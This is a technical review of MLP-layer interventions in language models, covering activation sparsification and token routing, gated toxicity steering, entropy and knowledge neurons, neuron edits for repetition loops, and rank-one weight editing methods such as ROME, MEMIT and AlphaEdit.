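In a gated MLP layer, a neuron whose gate factor σ(W_gate x) is close to zero usually adds very little, whatever its other factor is. The CATS method uses this as a signal by computing the gate factor for every neuron, setting those below a threshold to zero and skipping the rest of the work for those neurons. The signal and the intervention therefore involve the same neuron. The model has to multiply by the whole of W_gate, one of the layer's three large matrices, before it can skip anything, so if 44% of the neurons fall below the threshold, the layer saves at most 29% of its multiplications.

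CATS sets each layer's threshold so that a chosen percentage of activations falls below it. Paul, Yi and Yang (2026), in *Sensitivity-Aware Thresholding and Token Routing for Activation Sparsification in Large Language Models*, set it by the damage to the layer's output instead:

Err(t) = average of ‖y − y_t‖ / ‖y‖

Here y is the layer's normal output and y_t is its output with threshold t. Every MLP layer except the last gets the largest threshold whose error stays within a common limit, and the researchers adjust the limit until the overall share of zeroed activations reaches a target. The last MLP layer kept its CATS threshold because their method had an outsized effect on text generation there.

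With the new thresholds, zeroing 43.9% of activations in Llama-3.1-8B raised perplexity on WikiText-2 from 6.77 to 7.94, or 17%. The CATS thresholds raised it to 7.97. With about 26% zeroed, the new thresholds were slightly worse (7.03 against 7.01). The choice of thresholds therefore seems to matter little for perplexity, though at 43.9% the new ones gave an average accuracy 0.8 points higher on seven tasks. Both methods zero the smallest activations, so comparing them does not test the signal itself. Zeroing an equal number of random neurons would test it and would probably do far more harm, but Paul and colleagues did not measure this.

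In Qwen 3 8B, zeroing 28% of activations lowered perplexity on WikiText-2 from 10.52 to 10.18. Fine-tuning the thresholded model on web text lowered it to 8.41, with 46% of activations zeroed. The original model evidently fitted this kind of text poorly, so the gain from thresholding is only weak evidence that the zeroed activations were harmful in general.

### A table of safe tokens

Paul and colleagues also tried the signal that takes the least computation, the identity of the current token. They ran Llama-3.1-8B with and without thresholding on sample text and recorded how much the loss increased at each position, counting any decrease as zero. They stored the average increase for each token in the vocabulary in a table. When the model runs, tokens with a low average use the thresholded MLP layers throughout the network, and all others use the normal ones.

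They did not compare this table with a random choice of tokens, but the estimate used for Balogh's logistic gate also applies here. Thresholding a random share r of tokens should cause a share r of the total rise in log loss.

| Target share thresholded | RefinedWeb, token table | RefinedWeb, random (estimate) | WikiText-2, token table | WikiText-2, random (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.59 | 10.59 | 6.77 | 6.77 |
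| 25% | 11.04 | 11.00 | 7.01 | 7.05 |
| 50% | 11.43 | 11.42 | 7.24 | 7.33 |
| 75% | 11.86 | 11.86 | 7.51 | 7.63 |
| 100% | 12.31 | 12.31 | 7.94 | 7.94 |

On RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages, the token table does no better than chance. On WikiText-2, it avoids about 15% of the damage at the two higher shares, though this estimate is as rough as before. The researchers also set the shares on separate text and did not report the actual shares on the test sets. If the table sent fewer WikiText-2 tokens to the thresholded layers than intended, that alone could produce the small advantage.

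The result agrees with Balogh's earlier failure to find a stable list of tokens that need the nonlinearity. The scoring rule may also have made the table worse than it had to be. Suppose thresholding raises the loss on a token by 0.5 nats half the time and lowers it by 0.5 the other half. The average change in loss is zero, but the rule counts decreases as zero, so the token gets a score of 0.25. The table therefore avoids tokens on which thresholding has variable effects, as well as those on which it is harmful.

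In Qwen 3 8B the table did slightly better. With a target of 75%, perplexity on RefinedWeb was 14.89, compared with 14.99 for the intact model and 15.02 with thresholding everywhere. The 14.89 is less than 1% better than the estimate for a random choice, and the researchers give no measure of uncertainty.

The speed gains are also small. Llama-3.1-8B produced 32.1 tokens per second when intact, 37.1 with thresholding everywhere and 35.4 with half of its tokens thresholded. With a quarter thresholded, it produced 31.9, slightly slower than the intact model.

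### Conditional changes outside the MLP layer

Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state to change its behaviour, for example to make it less toxic. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on wanted and unwanted text. Adding it at every token can make harmless text worse, so researchers have looked for signals that show which tokens to steer. The two methods below are included because they test whether an internal signal can pick the right tokens. They don't intervene on MLP layers, but they affect later ones by changing the residual stream.

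Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, intervene on the output of the attention layers. At each layer they train a logistic gate h(t) to distinguish 32 toxic sentences from 32 harmless ones. It is often unclear which word makes a sentence toxic, so they train the gate on the average vector of each sentence and then apply it to individual tokens. If T(t) is the steered version of a vector t, the model continues with

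(1 − h(t)) · t + h(t) · T(t)

A gate value near 0 leaves the token unchanged, and a value near 1 applies the full change. The researchers tested three steering methods on three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each, they picked the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising Wikipedia perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU accuracy by at most 3%. The gate lowered toxicity in all nine combinations. With a simple difference vector in Qwen 2.5 7B, for instance, the toxicity rate was 29.4% without steering, 14.2% with steering at every token and 9.8% with the gate.

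This is better evidence for a signal than the router results provide. The researchers varied the steering strength over a wide range, with and without the gate. A gate with the same value everywhere would only rescale the strength, and the ungated runs already cover weaker steering. The improvement must therefore come from differences in the gate's value between tokens or between layers. Shuffling the gate values among the tokens within each layer would separate these two sources.

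In one example, they steered Qwen 2.5 away from the subject of bananas and gave it an unrelated prompt, the opening of a story about an old man in a forest. With ungated steering by the difference vector, the model continued with a remark about programming. With the gate, it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, act on the residual stream at layer 15 of Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B. They use the word "neuron" for a single coordinate of that vector, so their neurons are not the hidden units of an MLP layer. Their method keeps a gate for each token and adds two more for each coordinate:

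h ← h + α · g(h) · (m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

Here v is the steering vector, α is its strength, and g(h) is the token's gate. The fixed mask m_sep keeps only coordinates whose values clearly differ between wanted and unwanted text. The mask m_post changes from token to token. For each coordinate, the researchers fit one normal distribution to its values on wanted text and another to its values on unwanted text. They steer the coordinate only if its current value is more likely under the unwanted-text distribution.

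In Gemma-3, the toxicity rate was 6.52% without steering. Under the same kind of limit on lost quality, the gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues alone reduced it to 3.52%, and adding both masks reduced it to 0.48%. In Qwen-3, the corresponding rates were 6.42%, 4.06% and 2.32%, and m_post alone gave the lowest rate, 1.86%.

In seven of eight combinations of model, task and token gate, m_post alone beat m_sep alone. This suggests that a coordinate's current value carries information that a fixed list of coordinates lacks. In all eight, m_post also beat a simpler rule that steers a coordinate whenever its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of the unwanted average. That rule steers most coordinates, so m_post may do better partly because it changes fewer of them. Fereidouni and colleagues did not compare m_post with a random mask of the same size.

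Both teams report averages over many outputs, which can hide how many harmless outputs the intervention made worse. A gate that leaves the average benefit unchanged can still be useful if it makes fewer harmless outputs worse. Measuring this requires counting improvements and failures separately, as Balogh did for top-1 predictions.

### The signals compared

Of the work on learned gates covered so far, only *Learning to Skip for Language Modeling* reported a comparison with random gates at the same rate. For some of the other signals, the published figures are enough to estimate that comparison. Values in the table are per token and per layer unless stated otherwise.

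| Signal | Where it is read | What it predicts | Cost of reading it | Better than a rate-matched random gate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of consensus neurons firing (Balogh) | Seven neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small | Damage from removing that layer | About 0.1% of the layer's multiplications | Yes, by calculation: +2.5% perplexity against +4.1% |
| Balogh's logistic gate | MLP layer's input | Whether a linear map will do | One dot product | Probably, by estimate at layer 0 of four models |
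| Linear router (Zhao and colleagues) | Residual stream before each attention or MLP layer | Whether the token can skip the layer | Two dot products | Not tested |
| Two-layer router (Han and colleagues) | Residual stream before each attention or MLP layer | Whether a linear substitute will do | About 3.4 million multiplications in Llama-3.1-8B | Not tested |
| Size of the gate activation (Paul and colleagues) | Every neuron of a gated MLP layer | Whether that neuron's contribution is negligible | A third of the layer's multiplications | Not tested |
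| Token identity (Paul and colleagues) | Input text | Extra loss from thresholding | One table lookup for the whole model | By estimate in Llama-3.1-8B, no on web pages and slightly on Wikipedia |
| Logistic steering gate (Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues) | Attention layer's output | Resemblance to unwanted text | One dot product | Not tested, but better than ungated steering across strengths |
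| Masks for single coordinates (Fereidouni and colleagues) | Residual stream at layer 15 | Whether a coordinate's value is typical of unwanted text | A few operations per coordinate | Not tested, but better than a simpler range rule |

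## Changing single neurons and small groups of neurons

A neuron's activation can correlate with how much an MLP layer affects the prediction without causing that effect. Changing only that activation tests whether the neuron is a cause. Zeroing the neuron where it is active tests whether the prediction depends on it, and activating it where it is inactive tests whether it is enough to produce the effect.

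### An indicator with no visible effect

The clearest example of an indicator is neuron 2123 in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, whose firing tracks how much removing the layer harms predictions. When Balogh zeroed the neuron, perplexity changed by less than 0.1%, regardless of how many consensus neurons were firing. Keeping it active at positions where all seven consensus neurons fire had no measurable effect either. Balogh concluded that the neuron only reflects a result that thousands of other neurons jointly produce.

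Such a result could have two other causes. Several neurons may carry the same signal, so removing one has little effect, or the neuron may improve predictions at some positions and worsen them at others, so the average change is close to zero. Zeroing neuron 2123 together with the neurons that fire alongside it tests the first possibility.

### Removing groups

In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh sorted 20 neurons into three groups by how often they fire at positions where neuron 2123's activation exceeds 1.0. The five "core" neurons, which include neuron 2123, fire at 90–100% of these positions, the ten "differentiators" at 35–88%, and the five "specialists" at 14–37%. Balogh then zeroed each group throughout 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text. The output shares in the table apply where neuron 2123 is strongly active.

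| Neurons zeroed | Share of output length | Perplexity | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.79 | – | – |
| 5 core neurons | 54% | 31.86 | +0.2% | +0.1% to +0.4% |
| 10 differentiators | 23% | 32.20 | +1.3% | +0.9% to +1.7% |
| 5 specialists | 4% | 31.69 | −0.3% | −0.6% to −0.1% |
| All 20 | – | 32.44 | +2.1% | +1.6% to +2.5% |

The core neurons account for more than half of the output's length, but removing them raises the loss only a sixth as much as removing the differentiators does. The length of a neuron's output is evidently a poor guide to its effect on the loss.

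The 0.2% figure also averages over two opposite effects. Without the core neurons, perplexity rises by 2.4% where few consensus neurons fire and falls by 0.4% where many do. So the core neurons do help at the positions their activity marks out, but there are too few of these positions to change the average much.

Removing the three groups separately changes perplexity by a total of 1.2%, but removing all 20 neurons at once raises it by 2.1%, so each group partly compensates for the loss of the others. Removing all 20 increases log loss about an eighth as much as removing the whole layer. They make up only 0.7% of the layer's neurons and would account for 0.7% of the effect if every neuron contributed equally, so this group is clearly unusual. Comparing it with 20 other neurons whose output vectors are equally long would be a harder test, but Balogh did not zero even random groups for comparison.

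Ablating much larger groups can also have selective effects, but these are difficult to interpret. In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) identified 2,534 neurons in GPT-2 Small whose activations rise with how story-like a passage is. The rise in loss from ablating these neurons had a correlation of 0.84 with how story-like the passage was rated, compared with −0.04 for random sets of the same size. But neurons that are more active on stories contribute more there, so removing them will tend to disturb predictions on stories more, whatever the neurons do. A better comparison would use neurons whose activations correlate equally well with some other feature of stories, such as dialogue or the past tense.

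### Neurons that change confidence

Balogh argues that the core neurons have a small effect because they add a constant push towards function words, which the rest of the residual stream already supplies. An earlier paper, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), offers a better explanation. It examines six neurons in the same layer of the same model (584, 1611, 2123, 2378, 2870 and 2910). Three of these are in Balogh's core group and two are differentiators, but Balogh does not mention the overlap.

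Researchers call these entropy neurons because they change how widely the model spreads its probability. Their output vectors are unusually long but barely change the logits directly, because they point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. Stolfo and colleagues split the matrix into its singular vectors, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the matrix responds to that direction. In GPT-2 Small, roughly the dozen smallest of the 768 singular values are close to zero, and the output vectors of the six neurons lie almost entirely in the corresponding directions.

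The final normalisation turns this apparently useless output into an effect, because the output changes the standard deviation S that the normalisation divides by. Suppose a neuron adds a vector n that the unembedding ignores and that is at right angles to the rest of the stream, which has d entries. Then

S′ = √(S² + ‖n‖²/d)

z′_t ≈ (S/S′) · z_t

where z_t is the logit of token t before the change and z′_t is the logit after it. (This leaves out the constant that LayerNorm adds after dividing.) Every logit shrinks by the same factor, so the order of the tokens stays the same but the model becomes less confident. If the likeliest token leads the next by 3 logits, it is 20 times as probable. Raising S by 25% cuts the lead to 2.4 and the ratio to 11. To do that, n has to be three-quarters as long as the existing stream (measured after subtracting its mean), which explains why the output vectors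 need to be long. A vector that partly cancels what the stream already has in these directions does the opposite and raises confidence.

To test this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean on 25,600 tokens of web text. They measured the average absolute change in loss twice, once with S recomputed and once with S held at its original value. For 100 random neurons, the two results hardly differed. For the six entropy neurons, the change was much larger with S recomputed, and for some of them only a small fraction of the change remained when S was held fixed. They also found entropy neurons in LLaMA-2 7B, Gemma 2B, Phi-2 and two Pythia models.

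Averaging the loss can hide the effect of a neuron such as 2378, which slightly raises the loss where the model is right and prevents large losses where it is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues also tested this neuron on repeated passages of 100 tokens, where the second copy is very easy to predict. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average in the first copy, entropy on the second copy fell by up to 70%. The neuron was evidently reducing the model's confidence that the repetition would continue.

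Limiting neuron 2123 in the same way raised entropy slightly, so the neuron has some causal effect on confidence, even though Balogh found almost no effect on perplexity. Calling it a pure indicator is therefore accurate only for average perplexity. The results probably differ mainly because the studies used different measures, though they also used different text and replacement values. Balogh reported the net change in loss, in which increases and decreases cancel, while Stolfo and colleagues averaged the absolute change.

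The mechanism also casts doubt on Balogh's label for the core group, "vocabulary reset". The label rests partly on the tokens that the neurons' output vectors rank highest, such as "the", "in" and "and". Any vector produces a ranking of the vocabulary, but if the unembedding hardly responds to the vector, the scores differ only slightly. In one prompt, adding the core neurons' output changed the top prediction from "moon" to "the", but scaling could also explain this. LayerNorm's added constant has more influence when the rest of the stream shrinks, and it may raise the scores of common words.

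Token frequency neurons, a second type, change confidence more directly by raising or lowering each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. Surprisingly, one of them in Pythia-410M makes the model less confident by suppressing common tokens. The model apparently overestimates the probability of common tokens on average, so suppressing them brings its predictions closer to the real frequencies.

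### The same neurons without normalisation

If entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, they should stop working in a model that lacks it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, made such models from all four sizes of GPT-2. They replaced the varying divisor in each normalisation layer with a fixed average, one layer at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each replacement. On text whose tokens all appeared in the fine-tuning data, the finished models' loss was only about 0.03–0.10 nats higher than that of the best version with normalisation.

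The same neurons still had their long output vectors and weak link to the logits, but replacing their activations with the mean now had virtually no effect on the loss. This is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism, because any effect from small direct contributions to the logits would have remained.

In a control, ordinary fine-tuning with the normalisation left in place also made the entropy neurons much less influential, so part of the drop from the original GPT-2 comes from the fine-tuning. Baroni and colleagues have no good explanation for why fine-tuning has this effect. The neurons also mattered less in the larger models to begin with.

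After normalisation was removed, GPT-2 XL's mean loss on the unfiltered Pile rose from 2.44 to 130, but its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09. The model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences containing tokens absent from its fine-tuning data. One possible cause is that the disabled entropy neurons no longer limited its confidence. Another is the removal procedure itself.

### Answers from the context and answers from memory

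Since entropy neurons hold back confidence in repeated text, they might also stop a model from copying false statements. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Copying Modulation* with prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They recorded whether the model gave the answer in the prompt, the answer it had learned in training, or neither. Then they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons in the last MLP layer of Phi-1.5 with their averages and repeated the test. For comparison, they did the same with 100 random sets of 12 other neurons.

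| Original answer | Switched to the prompt's answer, entropy neurons removed | Same, random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| From training | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Neither | 2.5% | 0.3% |

In the paper's examples, the model switches away from an answer it had learned. For instance, it names English as Kentucky's official language with the neurons and Japanese without them. Only 0.4% of cases showed this kind of switch. Most of the effect came from prompts where the model had given neither answer. The share of answers that changed was near the 99th percentile of the random sets in Phi-1.5, Llama-3-8B and GPT-2, but only around the 91st or 92nd in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B. The effect is probably real in at least some of these models, and it is small in Phi-1.5.

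The effect is small partly because of the method. Tighidet and colleagues always took the model's most likely token, and shrinking every logit by the same factor can't change which token is most likely. The switches must come from any small direct effects of the neurons, or from the constant in LayerNorm, at positions where two answers were almost tied. Comparing the probabilities of the two answers would measure the neurons' main effect, which this test mostly misses.

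### Whether neurons store facts

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues proposed that a few MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. Their score for a neuron adds up how strongly the probability of the correct answer c responds as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value a_i:

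score_i = a_i · ∫₀¹ p′(α a_i) dα

Here p(a) is the probability of c when the neuron's activation is a, and p′ is the slope of p. They kept neurons that scored highly for several phrasings of the same fact. Suppressing these neurons lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 30% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by about the same amount.

Niu and colleagues (2024) object in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* that the same methods can locate and edit grammatical behaviour, such as the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They argue that MLP weights store patterns of which tokens go together, and that these patterns are not knowledge. A defender of Dai and colleagues can reply that the suppression results still stand, because if zeroing a few neurons makes the model less likely to predict one fact without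 affecting others, those neurons help to express that fact. The objection is stronger against the idea of a separate store of facts, because a method that works equally well on grammar can't show that such a store exists.

Balogh challenges the suppression results. Balogh applied the scoring method to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on 20 factual prompts, then zeroed the 20 top-scoring neurons for each prompt. The probability of the correct answer rose by 8.0 percentage points on average. It rose on 17 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, and fell noticeably on only one. The top-scoring neurons were also much the same across prompts, with eight of them appearing for at least 16 of the 20. This overlap is hard to reconcile with the idea that each fact has its own neurons. Balogh concludes that these neurons route information that attention has already supplied.

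The score's definition makes the rise in probability puzzling, though. When only neuron i varies, the integral works out to exactly

score_i = p(a_i) − p(0)

which is the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron. A high positive score therefore means that zeroing the neuron alone hurts the answer. For the group to have the opposite effect, either the neurons interact strongly or Balogh ranked them by the size of the score and ignored its sign. Balogh's description doesn't settle which. If the ranking ignored the sign, the top 20 could include many neurons that work against the answer, which Dai and colleagues would not have called knowledge neurons.

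Entropy neurons suggest another explanation for the 8-point gain. Stolfo and colleagues list two of the eight recurring neurons, 1611 and 2910, as entropy neurons. Removing a neuron that lowers the model's confidence raises the probability of the model's top prediction, whether or not it is correct. Measuring the logit gap between the correct answer and its closest rival, especially with the normalisation divisor held fixed, would help to distinguish this effect from a real gain in recall.

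Balogh also tried to read facts out of the last layer by adding up the contributions of about 3,040 neurons outside the named groups. The correct answer ranked in the top ten on 18 of 160 prompts. The top-ranked token after "300,000 km per" was "second", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for a prompt about France, and none of the 15 capitals ranked in the top ten. This is good evidence that the last layer doesn't retrieve most facts by itself. It is weaker evidence that the layer contributes nothing to retrieving them, because a layer can boost an answer that earlier layers have already ranked near the top.

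Neither side has tested the other's setting. Balogh accepts that the finding may not apply to BERT, and that MLP layers in the middle of a network seem to promote correct answers. A fair test would apply the scoring method of Dai and colleagues, with its filter across phrasings, to every layer of a GPT-style model. The filter might not remove Balogh's recurring neurons, since a neuron that responds to every prompt also responds to every phrasing of one fact, so the test would also need to check whether suppressing the neurons for one fact affects other facts.

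### Neurons and repetition loops

Changing a neuron permanently in the weights affects everything the model writes, so researchers can test the change on complete answers. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, used this method on a fault in Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when asked for a long factual list. The smallest model, E2B, listed 47 mostly correct constellations and then answered "Volans" for each of the remaining 41.

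The researchers scored each neuron in a promising layer on a recorded loop. Let t be the token that continues the loop and a_n(p) the neuron's activation at position p. The score is

Δ_n = −Σ_p a_n(p) · ∂ log p(t) / ∂a_n(p)

Multiplying a neuron's activation by the gradient gives a quick estimate of what zeroing the neuron would do. A negative score means that the neuron supports the loop. They then permanently changed the best candidates' output weights by zeroing them, reversing their sign, or making them larger or smaller. One of the four models, 26B, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small MLPs called experts. In that model, they switched off whole experts.

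In E2B, zeroing the three layer 10 neurons that most supported the loop reduced looping answers from 13 of 128 to 4. Reversing the sign of one of them reduced the number to zero. Reversal removes the neuron's support for the loop and also makes the neuron counteract it, so this result does not show that the loop depended on one neuron.

The researchers had also used these prompts and random seeds to choose the change. On new seeds and partly new prompts, the one-neuron version reduced looping answers only from 6 to 4 of 96, stopping five loops and starting three. A second version, which reverses this neuron a little less strongly and triples the output of another, did better. The next table gives the results on new prompts and seeds, with and without "thinking", where the model writes out its reasoning before answering. For each model, the researchers also made five random changes of the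 same kind and size in the same layers.

| Model | Change | Looping answers of 96 | Compared with random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 → 1 | Better than all five without thinking, no better with it |
| E4B | 3 neurons zeroed | 18 → 2 | Better than all five in both modes |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons zeroed | 13 → 3 | Better than all five with thinking, too few loops to judge without it |
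| 26B | 3 experts switched off | 9 → 6 | No better |

The result for E4B is the most convincing, because zeroing three of its 430,080 neurons prevented most of the loops and none of the random changes did as well, although only five random draws were tested. In 26B, and in E2B with thinking, the random changes did as well as the chosen ones. Even a small disturbance may be enough to end a loop, so stopping one is weak evidence that the changed neuron caused it.

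The scores were not stable either. When Lazaridis and colleagues recorded several loops on the same prompt in E4B, the neuron rankings had an average correlation of 0.056. In E2B, zeroing layers 13–15 affected the looping token most, but the changes that worked best were in layers 10 and 12. The later layers may write the repeated token, while the earlier ones may influence whether the model enters the loop. The researchers use the scores to find candidates and trust only the tests on complete answers.

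Reducing loops did not always improve the lists. With its two neurons changed, E2B covered 70% of the required items, down from 80%, and more often reached the length limit before finishing. With a higher length limit, 26B and 31B often produced endless self-corrections instead of verbatim loops. Changing a few neurons can stop a repetition, but it can't supply a fact the model lacks.

### Whether a neuron has one job

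The effect of changing one neuron is easiest to predict if the neuron does only one thing. For years most researchers assumed that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but several studies in 2026 disputed this. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described using as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

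In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so each gated neuron has two. Cammarata cautions that these shares depend on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job.

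The answer also depends on whether one looks at a neuron's inputs or its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produces the same output for two unrelated inputs. It adds the token "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by output, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

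Someone who zeroed this neuron to make the model forget the password cracker would also weaken its answer about the Gospel. A neuron with a single clear output can still serve many facts, so changing it everywhere rarely changes only one of them. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get even one fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to the fact. This fits neither the idea of one neuron per fact nor Balogh's view that the neurons only route.

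Strong activations matter far more than weak ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. If the normal loss were 2 nats, perplexity would rise by about 6%. They also replaced neurons' strong activations with values predicted from a short written description, which undid 73% of the reversible damage from removing the neuron. Zeroing a neuron at every position and averaging the result can make it look unimportant, because it is only weakly active at most positions. Intervening only where the neuron is strongly active, and on positive and negative activations separately, shows more clearly what it does.

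That 2.9% comes from one model, in which an additional expert that processes every token stayed intact. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same amount. The share kept fell with model size, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept per token rose about twentyfold. Neurons may be just as readable in a large model, but each prediction depends on many more of them, so changing any one is likely to have less effect.

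Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream avoids part of this problem, because the experimenter sets the vector's strength directly. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that such vectors steer a model's behaviour about as well as vectors from trained methods. A neuron can therefore be useful for pushing a model towards a concept even when zeroing it would barely change the model's predictions.

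## Rewriting MLP weights

Adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream lasts only as long as someone keeps adding it. An edit to the weights is permanent. If an editor adds a matrix Δ to W_out, then at a position where the neurons' activations form the vector k, the layer's output changes by

(W_out + Δ)k − W_out k = Δk

The edit's effect at each position depends only on k, so the editor wants Δk to be large and specific where the text mentions one subject, and close to zero elsewhere. Most methods first pick a layer and a token position, then compute Δ. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) still describes this "locate-then-edit" approach as a major paradigm.

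### One fact: ROME

Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats W_out (W from here on) as a memory that maps keys to values. In the older key-value interpretation each neuron is a separate slot, whereas in ROME the key is the whole vector of activations, so many facts can share the same neurons. To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, the method takes three steps:

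1. Choose the key. Run the model on the subject's name after 50 short random texts, record the activations at the last token of the name, and average them. Call the result k_s.
2. Choose the value. Use gradient descent to find the vector v_s that makes "Paris" most likely when it replaces the MLP layer's output at that token. A KL penalty keeps the predictions after "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones. No weights change yet.
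3. Change W to a new matrix Ŵ so that Ŵk_s = v_s, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. Let the columns of K be keys from ordinary text and those of V their values, and let C = KKᵀ. Meng and colleagues assume that training has already made W the best least-squares fit, so that WC = VKᵀ. They then minimise ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk_s = v_s. With a Lagrange multiplier Λ for the constraint, setting the derivative to zero gives

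ŴC = VKᵀ + Λk_sᵀ

Subtracting WC = VKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λk_sᵀ, so

Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k_s)ᵀ, with Λ = (v_s − Wk_s) / (k_sᵀC⁻¹k_s)

The value of Λ follows from putting Δ back into the constraint. K itself is unknown, but the formula needs only C, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia text. For any other key k, the output changes by

Δk = Λ · (k_sᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit adds the same vector Λ to the layer's output for every key k, scaled by how much k resembles the subject's key. In this comparison, C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions that are common in ordinary text.

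A layer with two neurons and two outputs shows the effect. Suppose W is the identity matrix, the neurons' mean squared activations on ordinary text are 9 and 1, and their activations are uncorrelated, so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal. Using an average instead of a sum for C makes no difference, because its scale cancels. The subject's key is (1, 1), which currently gives the output (1, 1), and the new answer requires (1, 3), so the update must add (0, 2). Then C⁻¹k_s = (1/9, 1), k_sᵀC⁻¹k_s = 10/9 and Λ = (0, 1.8), so Δ has the rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 1.8). The last column of the table shows the update without C, which has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

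| Key | Change in output with ROME | Change without C |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the subject | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (3, 0), only the busy neuron active | (0, 0.6) | (0, 3) |
| (0, 1), only the quiet neuron active | (0, 1.8) | (0, 1) |
| Mean squared change on ordinary text | 3.6 | 10 |

Both updates make the model give the new answer. ROME does about a third as much damage on average as the other update because it puts most of the change on the neuron that is usually inactive, but it does more damage on text that activates that neuron.

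### Many facts: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

ROME inserts one fact at a time. MEMIT, by Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, handles thousands at once. With the new keys as columns of K₁ and the outputs wanted for them as columns of M₁, the update is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, with R = M₁ − WK₁

Here C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how strongly to protect old associations. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error on new facts to reduce error on old ones. In the two-neuron example, with C₀ equal to C, MEMIT's formula moves the subject's output by (0, 1.05) instead of (0, 2).

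MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, 3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. For each fact, the method finds the vector that would produce the new answer if added to the residual stream at layer 8. It edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of that vector, reruns the model, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. The reruns are necessary because each edit changes the keys in later layers, and they also let later layers make up part of any shortfall.

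AlphaEdit, by Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, adds a stricter form of protection. If the columns of K₀ are the keys to protect, the method multiplies the update by a matrix P that removes every direction those keys use. Then PK₀ = 0 and

(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

so the layer's output for the protected keys stays the same however large the edit is. If all the protected keys in the two-neuron example had the form (x, 0), P would confine the edit to the second neuron. The key (3, 0) would then give exactly the same output as before. For a sequence of edits, AlphaEdit also penalises changes to the outputs for previously edited keys.

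In practice the guarantee is approximate. Fang and colleagues build K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, but an MLP layer in GPT-2 XL has only 6,400 neurons, so the keys normally use every direction at least slightly. The method therefore keeps the directions that the protected keys use very little, which are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01.

The usual test is CounterFact, a set of deliberately false facts. It checks whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one, and whether the old answer remains more probable for neighbouring subjects, such as other landmarks in Seattle. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B after 2,000 edits in batches of 100, including reproduced results from *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026).

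| Model | New answer wins, edit prompt | New answer wins, paraphrases | Old answer wins, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |
| AlphaEdit, reproduction | 99.3% | 93.4% | 69.0% |

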